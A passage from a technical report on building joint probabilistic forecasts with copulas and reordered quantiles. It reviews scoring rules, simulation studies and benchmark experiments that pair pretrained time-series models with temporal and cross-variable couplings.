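The short tails also affect totals. In the report's first example, two normal forecasts with standard deviations of 10 and a correlation of 0.6 had a 4.7% chance of a total more than 30 above its mean. With ten midpoint quantiles, each forecast's largest value is 16.4 above its mean and its next largest is 10.4 above. The total can exceed its mean by more than 30 only if both largest values fall in the same scenario, so the estimated chance is either 0 or 10%. Better ranks cannot fix this, so the forecaster needs more scenarios or direct draws, which can reach any part of the tail.

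Reordered scenarios are also dependent on each other. Once scenario 3 in the hand-worked example has the value 12, no other scenario can have it. Statisticians call this arrangement a Latin hypercube, and it invalidates the usual standard errors. The average total is 10.8 under every pairing, so the choice of ranks adds no sampling error to it, but the usual formula would give a standard error of 2.9. The arrangement is also lost if someone uses only part of the set. The first three scenarios have means of 6.3 and 3.3, while the full set has means of 6 and 4.8. A planner who can run a model only ten times should reorder ten new quantiles instead of taking ten scenarios from a set of 50.

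### Errors in the marginals

Reordering keeps each marginal forecast exactly, so a forecast that is biased or too narrow stays that way. In the Californian study, the raw weather model's predictions of temperature differences between neighbouring parts of a basin were uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with the actual differences. Calibrating each place separately left this error in the marginals, and none of the reordering methods could remove it, because the average difference between two quantities across the scenarios equals the difference between their marginal means, however the values are paired.

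Direct sampling has the same limitation on average, so it does not correct bad marginals. It does provide independent draws, unlimited numbers of scenarios and complete tails. Of 1,000 direct scenarios, an average of 100 fall above a 90% quantile, with a standard deviation of 9.5, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Direct sampling is simpler when scenarios take little computation to produce and use. Reordering is more valuable when each scenario feeds a slow model, such as a river flow simulation, and there is time to run only a few dozen.

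Reordering can also test whether simulated paths contain any real dependence. Nixtla does this by shuffling the values across paths, independently at each time step, which gives a baseline with exactly the same marginals but no dependence between time steps. Any difference in score between the original and shuffled paths must then come from how the values are paired.

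## Simulations in which the true dependence is known

In a simulation, researchers choose the process that generates the outcomes. They therefore know the correct joint forecast, can measure how far any other forecast falls short of it, and can repeat the experiment thousands of times to reduce the effect of chance. A simulation cannot show whether real forecast errors behave like the assumed process. Fitting a Gaussian copula to data drawn from a Gaussian copula is an easy test, so simulations are more informative when researchers deliberately make part of the fitted model wrong.

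### Three scores

A scoring rule gives a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and lower is better for all the scores here. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) applies to one marginal forecast *F* and one outcome *y*:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

*X* and *X′* are independent draws from *F*. If the forecast is a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error. A correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an average CRPS of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

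The *energy score* extends the second form to a joint forecast. **X** and **X′** are now whole scenarios, **y** is the vector of outcomes, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\mathrm{ES}=E\|\mathbf X-\mathbf y\|-\tfrac12E\|\mathbf X-\mathbf X'\|.$$

The *variogram score* compares the differences between quantities. Scheuerer and Hamill proposed it in 2015 in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*:

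$$\mathrm{VS}_p=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

The weights *w*<sub>ij</sub> are usually all 1, and *p* is usually 0.5 or 1. For two standard normal quantities and *p* = 1, the expected absolute difference is 1.13 under independence and 0.71 with a correlation of 0.6. If the outcomes are 0.5 apart, the variogram score is 0.79 for the independent forecast and 0.09 for the correlated one, counting the pair twice as the formula does.

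A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast has a better average score than the true distribution, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. The CRPS is strictly proper for one quantity, and the energy score is strictly proper for several. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on differences between quantities, so adding 10 to every value in every scenario leaves it unchanged.

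### Reactions to a wrong correlation

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, questioned whether the energy score can distinguish forecasts with good dependence from those with bad. They simulated two normal quantities and a forecaster with the right means and variances but the wrong correlation, then measured how much higher, in percent, the forecaster's average score was than the correct forecast's. The largest possible increase was 7.4%, when the quantities were perfectly correlated and the forecaster assumed independence. The limit rises with more quantities but stays below 15% even with hundreds.

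For two normal quantities, both scores have exact expected values. With *p* = 1, true correlation ρ and forecast correlation *r*, the variogram score increases by the fraction

$$\frac{2}{\pi-2}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1-\rho}}\right)^2.$$

The energy score requires an elliptic integral. The table gives the results for a few cases.

| True correlation | Forecast correlation | Increase in energy score | Increase in variogram score |
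|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.4% | 59% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.9% | 268% |
| −0.8 | 0.3 | 4.9% | 25% |

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated the study and objected to measuring a score by its percentage increase over the correct forecast's score, which makes the energy score look almost useless. The percentage depends on the size of the correct forecast's score, which has little to do with how reliably the score identifies the better forecast. For example, if two quantities are perfectly correlated, their difference is always zero, so the correct forecast has a variogram score of zero and any error is an infinite percentage increase.

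They used the Diebold–Mariano test instead. Let Δ<sub>t</sub> be the wrong forecast's score on outcome *t* minus the correct forecast's score on the same outcome. With *N* independent outcomes, the test statistic is

$$\frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta/\sqrt N},$$

where *s*<sub>Δ</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences. A small average difference is easy to detect if it hardly varies from one outcome to the next.

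With 512 outcomes and a true correlation of zero, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more whenever the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The variogram score reached that level only when the forecast correlation was at least 0.6 or at most −0.5. Ziel and Berk also included the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's means and covariances and is ideal for normal data. Its thresholds were 0.4 and −0.4, so the energy score was almost as powerful. The variogram score does better when the true correlation is high.

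These results also show how much data a comparison needs. The statistic grows with √*N*, so an error that gives a statistic of 4 with 512 outcomes gives about 1.25 with 50, which is too small to detect the error. Overlapping forecast horizons would make the error harder to detect.

Ziel and Berk designed a new score to react more strongly to dependence. It multiplies the average CRPS by an energy score computed on PITs. In the last row of the table, it increased by about 12%, more than twice as much as the energy score, but its test statistics were lower. This is good evidence against judging scores by their percentage increases.

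A second experiment adapted a design by Scheuerer and Hamill, with a true correlation of 0.71 between two quantities. The wrong forecasts were all equally far from the truth in expected log-likelihood. One assumed a correlation of zero, another assumed 0.89, and others had variances multiplied by 0.48 or 2.63 or had shifted means. With 256 outcomes, the average test statistics ranged from about 3 to 8 for the energy score and from about 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score detected wrong variances and correlations about as well as these two scores, but it cannot detect a shift that is the same for both quantities.

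The third experiment is closer to a practical problem for copulas. A household showers in exactly one of three morning hours, so its electricity use has one peak at an unknown time. A forecast that treats the hours as independent has perfect marginals but gives a 30% chance of no shower and a 4% chance of three. With only 32 outcomes, the energy score distinguished the true model from this forecast and six others. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to distinguish it from at least one of the seven. Means and covariances are not enough to establish that exactly one peak must occur.

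### The number of scenarios

The shower experiment used 16,384 scenarios per forecast. With 16 scenarios, the energy score had much less power against most of the wrong forecasts. Against three of them it needed about 1,024 scenarios to reach full power, and against the independent forecast even 16,384 may not have been enough. The variogram score worked about as well with 16 or 32 scenarios as with thousands. When Ziel and Berk raised the number of hours from three to nine, almost every score lost power. With enough scenarios, the energy score could still identify the true model, but the other scores could not.

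A small scenario set also has a worse average energy score, even if the forecast is correct. Many programs estimate the second term by averaging over all *M*² pairs of scenarios, including each scenario paired with itself at distance zero. This makes the term too small by a factor of 1 − 1/*M*. For random draws from the correct joint forecast, the expected score becomes

$$\Big(1+\frac1M\Big)\times\text{the score of the exact forecast}.$$

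With 50 scenarios the penalty is 2%, more than the 1.4% for ignoring a correlation of 0.6. Dividing by *M*(*M* − 1) removes the penalty when the scenarios are random draws. Comparisons between methods should therefore use the same number of scenarios and the same formula.

A later simulation study, *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021), measured the relative distance between the scores of wrong models and the score of the true model. This distance averaged 1.23 for the energy score, and 2.79, 5.30 and 78.13 for variogram scores with *p* = 0.5, 1 and 2. But the variogram score with *p* = 2 sometimes ranked several wrong models above the true one. The study concludes that this kind of distance measure is inadequate on its own, which supports Ziel and Berk's objection. It makes sense to report both the energy score and a variogram score with *p*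 = 0.5 or 1, and to test the score differences.

### Estimators with right and wrong marginals

Simulation can also check the estimators of the copula parameters. Kim, Silvapulle and Silvapulle (2007), in *Comparison of semiparametric and parametric methods for estimating copulas*, compared full maximum likelihood, IFM and the rank-based estimator, and found that the first two are not robust to wrongly chosen marginal distributions. Earlier, Silvapulle, Kim and Silvapulle (2004), in *Robustness of a semiparametric estimator of a copula*, simulated cases with correctly and wrongly chosen marginals and judged the rank-based estimator better than the parametric ones.

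The rank method cannot beat full maximum likelihood in large samples when the whole model is correct, so its advantage must come from wrong marginals or small samples.

For the earlier example with two lognormal quantities, we can calculate how many observations it takes for wrong marginals to matter. Fitting normal marginals made IFM converge to a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.60, a bias of 0.12. The rank estimator converges to the right value, with a standard error of 0.64/√*n*. This standard error equals IFM's bias at about 28 observations, and at 200 observations the bias is 2.7 times the standard error.

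### Forecasts of totals

In Mogliani and Odendahl's earlier example, a sum of twelve monthly values with an autocorrelation of 0.6, accounting for the dependence improved the CRPS by about 7% and the tail scores by 15 to 18%. These gains look small, given that the forecast that ignored the dependence had a standard deviation 45% too low. The exact calculation below, for the same process at three levels of autocorrelation, helps explain them.

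| Autocorrelation | Standard deviation of the total, assuming independence | Increase in CRPS | Totals below the forecast's 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% too low | 1.7% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 45% too low | 6.5% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 62% too low | 13.5% | 31% |

The CRPS responds weakly to errors in spread, because both forecasts have the same centre and most totals fall near it. These errors matter much more to a user who prepares for the worst 10% of cases, because at an autocorrelation of 0.6, totals that should occur one year in ten occur almost one year in four.

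In their Monte Carlo study, Mogliani and Odendahl dropped the assumption that the forecaster knows the autocorrelation. They simulated quarterly growth that depends on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, and on a second variable. They deliberately misspecified the forecasting models by leaving out the second variable. The random shocks were normal, skewed, or skewed with heavy tails. In each simulation, they estimated the correlation matrix from only 50 past forecast origins.

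The target was annual-average growth one, two and three years ahead, over 500 simulated data sets. With coefficients of 0.4 and 0.7, the copula forecasts had a CRPS about 3 to 7% lower than forecasts assuming independence, and a tail-weighted CRPS about 5 to 15% lower. With a coefficient of 0.1, the copula gave no gain. Estimating correlations close to zero adds noise, and the copula did slightly worse than independence when Mogliani and Odendahl tested each against the optimal forecast.

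At higher persistence, the same test rejected equal accuracy between the copula and optimal forecasts about 5% of the time even with skewed shocks, which matches the test's error rate. It rejected equal accuracy much more often for the independent forecasts.

Shortening the record to 25 origins made the gains slightly smaller, and varying the number of observations used to fit the forecasting model from 100 to 400 hardly mattered. This is encouraging for short records, but the setting is favourable because there are few horizons and the correlations between them are stable.

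The non-Gaussian shocks are also a mild test of the Gaussian copula, because the errors at different horizons are still weighted sums of shared shocks, which produces fairly regular dependence. The study does not simulate quantities that become more strongly dependent in a crisis.

Another experiment drew the model's coefficients at random and sorted 1,000 simulations by the determinant of the estimated correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 under independence and falls toward 0 as the errors approach perfect correlation. The gains were largest at small determinants and tended to disappear near 1. A forecaster can compute the determinant before deciding whether to use a copula, but it also depends on the number of horizons. For a first-order autoregression over four quarters, it is 0.61 with a coefficient of 0.4 and 0.21 with a coefficient of 0.7. Both values would be lower over twelve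 quarters.

Mogliani and Odendahl also compared the copula method with regressing the annual figure directly on its own past, which needs no joint forecast. In a simplified year of two periods, the copula method's mean squared error one year ahead is 20 to 40% lower for autocorrelations between 0.1 and roughly 0.6. Most of this gain comes from using the latest observation, which a regression on annual figures combines with older ones. In the simulations, the two methods performed about equally from the second year on.

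### Probabilities of joint events

Ng and Tao tested confidence intervals for the probability of an event such as three variables all falling below a threshold next period. The intervals should contain the true probability in 95% of simulated data sets. Their main designs have three variables, records of 250, 1,000 or 4,000 periods, and either weak or strong persistence. Gaussian or Clayton copulas connect the shocks. The copulas use the PITs from the forecasts issued at the time.

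In these designs, the intervals covered the true probability 94.1 to 95.5% of the time. This required two precautions. First, Ng and Tao calculated the intervals on the log-odds scale, because a symmetric interval around a small probability can extend below zero. With 250 periods, strong persistence and Gaussian shocks, symmetric intervals for the probability of a joint fall below −1 covered the true value only 84.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the log-odds intervals.

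The second precaution was to include the uncertainty of the current marginal forecasts. With 1,000 periods, omitting it reduced coverage from 94.9% to 50.6% for Gaussian shocks and from 94.1% to 35.8% for Clayton shocks. Omitting only the extra variance from keeping old PITs reduced coverage by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

The loss of accuracy from keeping the PITs was also small. Recomputing them gave a lower root mean squared error in 35 of 36 comparisons, but for the joint fall below −1 the difference was at most about 4%.

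Choosing the wrong copula family made a much larger difference. When the shocks followed Clayton copulas, fitting Clayton copulas beat fitting Gaussian ones in all 54 combinations of design, event and treatment of the PITs. In the design with 4,000 periods and strong persistence, the error for the joint fall was 0.0116 with the Gaussian fit and 0.0044 with the Clayton fit. The Gaussian fit's intervals contained the true probability only about 12% of the time.

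An example with two standard normal quantities shows why. Their Kendall's τ is 0.3, the value Ng and Tao used for the first two pairs.

| Event | Gaussian copula | Clayton copula |
|---|---|---|
| Both below −1 | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Both above 1 | 5.8% | 4.1% |

A Gaussian copula must give the joint fall and the joint rise the same probability, so it understates the probability of the fall and overstates that of the rise. More data do not correct this error, because the estimates converge to the wrong probability and the intervals narrow around it.

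Wrong marginals cause the same problem. When the shocks followed a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the fitted marginals were normal, coverage was 58.9% with 1,000 periods and fell to 33.3% with 4,000. The intervals also failed in short records with weak Clayton dependence. With 250 periods, the method produced an interval in only 64.6% of data sets, and coverage was 62.8% when Ng and Tao counted the missing intervals as failures. With 1,000 periods, coverage rose to 92.9%.

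### Sources of dependence for weather forecasts

For weather forecasts, a simulation with known dependence can compare ensemble copula coupling (ECC), the Schaake shuffle and the Gaussian copula. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) notes that comparative studies have often found that ECC and the Schaake shuffle perform similarly. But a simulation can favour any of the three methods, because its designer decides how well the raw ensemble and the historical record represent the dependence in today's errors.

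Suppose the weather at each of two sites is the sum of a shared signal, which the forecasts capture fully, and an error. The signal and both errors have variance 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.3. The observations then have a correlation of (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65, which the Schaake shuffle reproduces. ECC reproduces the correlation in the raw ensemble, which may be right, or far too high if the weather model makes neighbouring sites too similar. The table uses exact normal marginals, many scenarios, and the formulas given earlier.

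| Source of dependence | Correlation in the scenarios | Increase in energy score | Increase in variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, very long record of errors | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian copula, 50 past errors | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Independent baseline | 0 | 0.3% | 7% |
| Schaake shuffle | 0.65 | 0.6% | 15% |
| ECC, ensemble correlation correct | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| ECC, ensemble correlation too high | 0.80 | 1.4% | 38% |

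The Schaake shuffle does worse than assuming independence here, because the forecasts already account for most of what makes the two sites vary together. If the forecasts contained no information about the signal, as at very long horizons, the errors would have the same correlation as the observations, 0.65, and the shuffle would be exactly right.

*COBASE* describes a variant called Sim Schaake, which lies between these cases. It takes observations from past days whose ensemble forecasts resembled today's. In this example, the signal would be nearly the same on all the selected days, so the observations would differ mainly in their errors and have a correlation close to 0.3. The method needs an archive long enough to contain many similar days.

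The way each method samples the marginals can also distort a comparison. The usual Gaussian copula method draws random values from the marginal forecasts, while ECC and the Schaake shuffle often reorder equally spaced quantiles. With 50 scenarios, the random draws alone could raise the energy score by up to 2%, more than any difference in that column of the table. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026), which compares methods on wind speeds, avoids the problem by using the version of the Gaussian copula from *COBASE*, which reorders the same quantiles as the other methods.

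## Experiments that hold the marginals fixed

An experiment on real forecasts can isolate the effect of dependence, even though it cannot measure how far a copula falls short of the correct joint distribution, which nobody knows. The experimenter gives every method the same set of values for each quantity, so the methods differ only in how they combine those values into scenarios. Each quantity's marginal score is then the same for every method, and any difference in a joint score comes from how the values were combined.

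For example, suppose the forecasts for two quantities each have the fixed values 0 and 10, and the outcomes are 9 and 8. One method pairs equal values, giving the scenarios (0, 0) and (10, 10), and another pairs opposite values, giving (0, 10) and (10, 0).

| | Scenarios (0, 0) and (10, 10) | Scenarios (0, 10) and (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS of the first quantity | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| CRPS of the second quantity | 2.50 | 2.50 |
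| Energy score | 3.60 | 5.11 |
| Variogram score, *p* = 0.5 | 2.00 | 9.35 |

The copula that scores best in such an experiment is the one that works best with the given marginals, which may not be the true copula. Suppose two quantities have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, but their forecasts have standard deviations of 0.9. Scenarios with the true correlation make the standard deviation of the sum 10% too small, while scenarios with a correlation of 0.6 get it right.

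### Three pretrained models and 14 tasks

Choi and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind, using 14 tasks from the public forecasting benchmark FEV-bench. Each task has 3 to 28 variables and 8 to 168 horizons. The marginals came from three pretrained models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, without further training. The main comparison has 654 evaluation cells, each of which is one group of related series forecast from one origin by one model.

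The models issue only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. Choi and colleagues interpolate linearly between these. Above the 90% quantile, every halving of the remaining probability adds the gap between the 80% and 90% quantiles, so the 95% quantile is one gap higher and the 97.5% quantile two gaps higher. They then take 10, 50 or 100 equally spaced quantiles and reorder them in five ways:

- The independent baseline uses random ranks.
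- The temporal coupling gives horizons *k* steps apart a latent correlation of ρ<sup>k</sup>. For ρ they take the correlation between neighbouring values in each variable's history, after converting ranks to normal scores, and use the median across variables.
- The cross-variable coupling uses the historical correlations between variables at the same time, and treats different horizons as independent.
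- The combined coupling multiplies the two kinds of correlation.
- The Schaake coupling takes its ranks from recent stretches of history as long as the forecast.

The scores are the energy score and two variogram scores with *p* = 0.5. The temporal variogram score compares the same variable at two horizons, and the cross-variable one compares two variables at the same horizon. Choi and colleagues also compute the CRPS of the average and maximum over all variables and horizons. The table shows the percentage by which each coupling lowered the scores relative to independence, with 100 scenarios.

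| Coupling | Energy | Temporal variogram | Cross-variable variogram | CRPS of the average | CRPS of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 2.65 | 21.64 | 0.00 | 10.32 | 24.62 |
| Cross-variable | 0.02 | −0.02 | 4.71 | 2.53 | 4.72 |
| Combined | 2.52 | 21.61 | 4.69 | 6.56 | 26.07 |
| Schaake | 1.79 | 20.06 | 3.92 | 5.83 | 21.34 |

Some of the zeros follow from how the couplings are constructed. The temporal coupling leaves different variables independent, so it cannot change the cross-variable variogram score except by chance. Likewise, the cross-variable coupling can change the temporal score only by chance.

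The results change little with fewer scenarios, except for the maximum, where the combined coupling gains 16.7% with 10 scenarios, 24.5% with 50 and 26.1% with 100. Ten midpoint quantiles stop at the 95% level, which limits how much the coupling can affect the peak.

### Why the energy score barely moved

Adding historical correlations between variables improved the energy score by only 0.02%. Much of the explanation is how few pairs of quantities this coupling affects. For a large number *d* of normal quantities with equal variances, using a wrong correlation matrix *R* in place of the true matrix *R*\* raises the energy score by a fraction of approximately

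$$\frac{1}{8d^2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(R_{ij}-R^*_{ij}\big)^2.$$

One of the tasks has seven variables and 24 horizons, so *d* = 168 and the correlation matrix has 28,224 entries. Only 1,008 of them link two different variables at the same hour. If all of these correlations are 0.6 and the forecaster sets them to zero, the energy score rises by only 0.16%. Ignoring a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring hours raises the score more, by 0.5%, because it affects more entries. The cross-variable variogram score uses only the same-hour pairs of different variables, so the other pairs do not dilute the improvement.

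In Ziel and Berk's tests with ten scenarios, the cross-variable coupling improved the energy score by only 0.02%, but the improvement was consistent enough that its 95% interval excluded zero.

The evidence is weaker that adding correlations between variables helps a forecaster who already uses temporal coupling. The energy score was 0.13 percentage points worse with the combined coupling than with the temporal one, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.32, and the difference for the maximum was also uncertain. The combined coupling beat the Schaake coupling by 0.72 points on the energy score and 4.7 points on the maximum.

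For the average over all variables and horizons, the combined coupling looks worse than the temporal one, gaining 6.6% instead of 10.3%. The 6.6% figure depends heavily on one air-quality task with only three evaluation cells per model, where the combined coupling nearly doubled the CRPS. Without that task, the combined coupling's average gain is 14.6%. Choi and colleagues treat this measure as supplementary because a small baseline score can make such ratios unstable.

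Independent scenarios have a much better energy score than a single path. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the path made of each marginal's median averaged 12.2, compared with 8.9 for ten independent scenarios and 8.8 with the combined coupling. Most of the improvement comes from having a spread of values rather than from the coupling.

### Equal, shuffled and fixed correlations

The gains could come from adding almost any positive dependence, so Choi and colleagues tested three simpler substitutes for the estimated correlations.

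One control replaced all the correlations between variables with their average. Another kept the estimated correlations but randomly reassigned the variables' labels, so the correlation between temperature and pressure might be applied to humidity and wind. Both controls left the temporal part unchanged. With ten scenarios, the original estimated correlations had a better cross-variable variogram score than either control on 12 of the 14 tasks. The average correlation achieved roughly a fifth of the improvement over independence and the shuffled correlations less than a tenth, so most of the improvement depended on matching the correlations to the right pairs of variables.

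The temporal result was different. Choi and colleagues replaced the estimated ρ with four fixed values, using 100 scenarios and no dependence between variables.

| Value of ρ | Gain in energy score (%) | Gain in temporal variogram score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from history | 2.64 | 21.52 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 7.26 |
| 0.9 | 2.42 | 20.27 |
| 0.99 | 2.59 | 14.64 |

A fixed value of 0.9 did almost as well as estimating ρ separately for each forecast. The difference was 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.7, so the experiment does not show that estimation helps. Still, nobody could be sure in advance that 0.9 was a better guess than 0.5 or 0.99. The energy score is also nearly the same for the estimated value and 0.99, although the two can imply very different paths. For example, values 24 steps apart have a correlation of 0.79 if ρ is 0.99, but 0.08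 if ρ is 0.9.

### Tasks where the cross-variable coupling failed

The combined coupling improved the temporal variogram score on all 14 tasks, by 4% to 62%. It improved the cross-variable score on 11 and made it worse on the other three: daily electricity-transformer data (−0.6%), quarterly US economic data (−3.9%) and weekly new COVID cases in the UK (−9.1%).

All three have short histories, of 164, 106 and 73 time steps. The five tasks with 2,048 steps of history all improved, by 6.7 to 14.5%, while the nine with shorter histories improved by 1.4% on average. Noisy correlation estimates are a likely reason, since a correlation estimated from 73 independent observations has a standard error of up to 0.12, and weekly case counts are far from independent. But the series with short histories are also economic and epidemic ones, whose dependence may change more than that of weather or machines.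 The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The 14 tasks also come from only about eight sources, with four from UK COVID data and three from the same transformers, so they provide less independent evidence than 14 unrelated tasks would.

Choi and colleagues tested whether a copula still helps when a model is given the history of every variable, since such a model might already account for what makes the variables move together and leave little dependence in its errors. They ran each model once with only one variable's history at a time and once with all of them. With ten scenarios, the combined coupling improved the cross-variable score by 2.1 to 3.4% when models had one history at a time and by 3.2 to 4.4% when they had all of them, so access to the other variables did not make the copula redundant. The two sets of marginals differ, so the larger gain with all the histories does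 not mean that giving a model more variables increases the need for a copula.

### Reordering compared with direct sampling

Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with direct draws, so the values for each quantity were no longer identical across methods. The table gives the percentage gains over independence, with the reordered result before the direct one.

| Coupling | Scenarios | Energy | Temporal variogram | Cross-variable variogram |
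|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 10 | 2.89 / 2.62 | 19.51 / 22.79 | 4.25 / 6.94 |
| Combined | 100 | 2.52 / 2.51 | 21.61 / 21.86 | 4.69 / 4.94 |
| Schaake | 10 | 2.54 / −1.48 | 17.99 / 21.11 | 4.12 / 6.87 |
| Schaake | 100 | 1.79 / 1.31 | 20.06 / 20.52 | 3.92 / 3.54 |

With 100 scenarios, the combined coupling gives nearly the same gains whether the scenarios are reordered or sampled directly. Under direct sampling, each coupling's average CRPS for the individual quantities is within 0.02% of the independent baseline's. Reordering is therefore not responsible for the main results.

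The direct Schaake method did worse than independence on the energy score with ten scenarios. It builds a pool of at most ten historical templates, then picks one at random for each scenario, with replacement. Ten picks from ten templates yield only 6.5 distinct templates on average, and scenarios that share a template are identical. Reordering uses each template once if there are enough. A forecaster who wants more scenarios than templates should therefore use a Gaussian copula or add variation within each template.

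The reordered Schaake method has a different weakness in the hourly transformer task, where each forecast covers 168 hours. The history contains only 12 non-overlapping stretches of that length, which is enough for ten scenarios but not for 100. For 100, the procedure uses the most recent overlapping stretches, each starting an hour after the one before, so all 100 templates come from about 11 days of data.

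Raw energy scores can be compared only when the number of scenarios and the sampling method match. The independent baseline scored 8.91 with ten reordered quantiles and 9.28 with ten direct draws, although both represent the same joint forecast. Choi and colleagues use the formula that divides by *N*(*N* − 1), which is fair for independent draws but gives reordered sets too good a score. Ten midpoint quantiles have too little spread, so the scenarios lie closer to the outcome. Since no two scenarios share a value, they are still almost as far from each other as independent draws would be. Closeness to the outcome and distance between scenarios both improve the score by lowering it. For many independent normal quantities, the score falls by about 5% with ten scenarios and 0.5% with 100. The measured gaps were 4.0% and 0.4%. The average of 8.91 is therefore better than the exact forecast would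 get, but comparisons within one sampling method are still valid.

Reordering has an advantage when the score treats the finite set of paths as the forecast. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a score on 94 tasks. The score, called path skill, combines six others: the energy score, an energy score for step-by-step changes, a variogram score, and the CRPS of the total, the maximum and the time at which the series first exceeds its recent maximum. It is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last season and 1 for a perfect forecast. With a temporal Gaussian copula on TimesFM-3's quantiles, 32 random paths had a skill of 0.537, and 32 paths with evenly spread values had 0.545. Random sampling needed 128 paths to reach 0.546. With 512 paths, the two kinds of sampling were equally good.

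### Copulas against autoregressive sampling

The temporal coupling that Choi and colleagues test follows Baron and colleagues, who forecast one series at a time. They calculate the correlation between neighbouring values in the series' history and use powers of that correlation as the latent correlations between horizons. They test this on more than 105,000 series from four public collections, with horizons of 4 to 48 steps and ten paths per series.

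The experiments compare the copula with two alternatives. Independent sampling uses the same marginal forecasts as the copula, so differences in their variogram scores reflect dependence, apart from the noise of ten random draws. Autoregressive sampling draws one step, adds the drawn value to the history, and runs the model again for the next step. Its marginals differ from the copula's from the second step on, so comparing the two mixes the effects of dependence and marginal accuracy.

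The copula generally matched or beat autoregressive sampling on the variogram score, and it often had a better CRPS. On daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, which had 14 horizons, the CRPS advantage was largest at the later ones. A copula can't improve the marginals it starts from, so the CRPS gain comes from avoiding errors that autoregressive sampling introduces. Baron and colleagues attribute these errors to small biases in early steps that grow as the model conditions on its own draws. In one example, the history rises in almost a straight line, but some autoregressive paths stop rising and others suddenly grow exponentially.

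The copula's clearest advantage over autoregressive sampling is speed. Autoregressive sampling of ten paths over 14 days needs up to 140 runs of the model, while the copula needs one run whatever the number of paths. On the daily M4 series, the copula was 3.7 times faster with Chronos-Bolt, 72.4 times faster with TiRex and 100.4 times faster with TimesFM. Independent sampling is as fast as the copula.

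### More elaborate copulas

A single parameter estimated from history describes dependence only crudely, and Yao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether richer descriptions do better. They kept the quantile forecasts fixed and tried eight couplings across time. The table shows the path skill of six of them on TimesFM-3's quantiles, using 32 paths with evenly spread values. The flat tails stay at the 10% and 90% quantiles beyond those levels, and the exponential tails extend past them.

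| Dependence between horizons | Flat tails | Exponential tails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.492 | 0.475 |
| Same rank at every horizon | 0.467 | 0.474 |
| One parameter, estimated from history | 0.534 | 0.545 |
| One correlation for each time lag | 0.507 | 0.499 |
| Ranks from past stretches of data | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Vine copula | 0.530 | 0.536 |

The one-parameter model did best with both flat and exponential tails. Estimating more correlations from the same history probably added more noise than information. The same-rank coupling, which makes every path uniformly high or low, did worse than independence with flat tails and about the same with exponential tails.

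The best choice of tails depends on the coupling. Exponential tails are more realistic, but they made the independent scenarios worse. Under independence, a 24-step path has a 92% chance of containing at least one value above its step's 90% quantile, where the upper tail begins. Flat tails limit how much these values inflate the path's maximum. A good temporal copula gathers them into fewer paths, so exponential tails can help. Comparisons of couplings should therefore use the same tails.

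Yao, Zhang and colleagues also have a forecasting model, PathFM, that learns to generate whole paths instead of quantiles. In the most direct test of learned dependence, they kept all 128 values that PathFM generated for each quantity and changed only how they combined those values into paths.

| Pairing of the same values | Path skill |
|---|---|
| PathFM's own paths | 0.552 |
| Temporal copula estimated from history | 0.532 |
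| Independent | 0.467 |

The simple history-based copula achieved about three quarters of the gain that PathFM's own pairing has over independence. The remaining gap of 0.020, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.027, is evidence that the copula misses real dependence. However, PathFM's values are spread somewhat too narrowly. With 512 paths, its 90% intervals contained 86.5% of outcomes. Some of the gap may therefore come from pairings that compensate for this narrowness.

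PathFM's lead over TimesFM-3 with the copula was largest with 64 steps of history, at 0.032, and fell to 0.007 with 8,192 steps. A copula estimated from history is probably less accurate when the history is short. However, the two systems also have different marginals, which may get worse at different rates as the history gets shorter.

### Learned copulas for pretrained models

Another approach is to keep a pretrained model's marginals and train a small network to supply the copula. The idea is older than most pretrained forecasters. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) describes a 2019 neural version of inference for margins by Ruofeng Wen and Kari Torkkola, in which a network learns the quantile functions and a later step fits a data-dependent correlation matrix across horizons.

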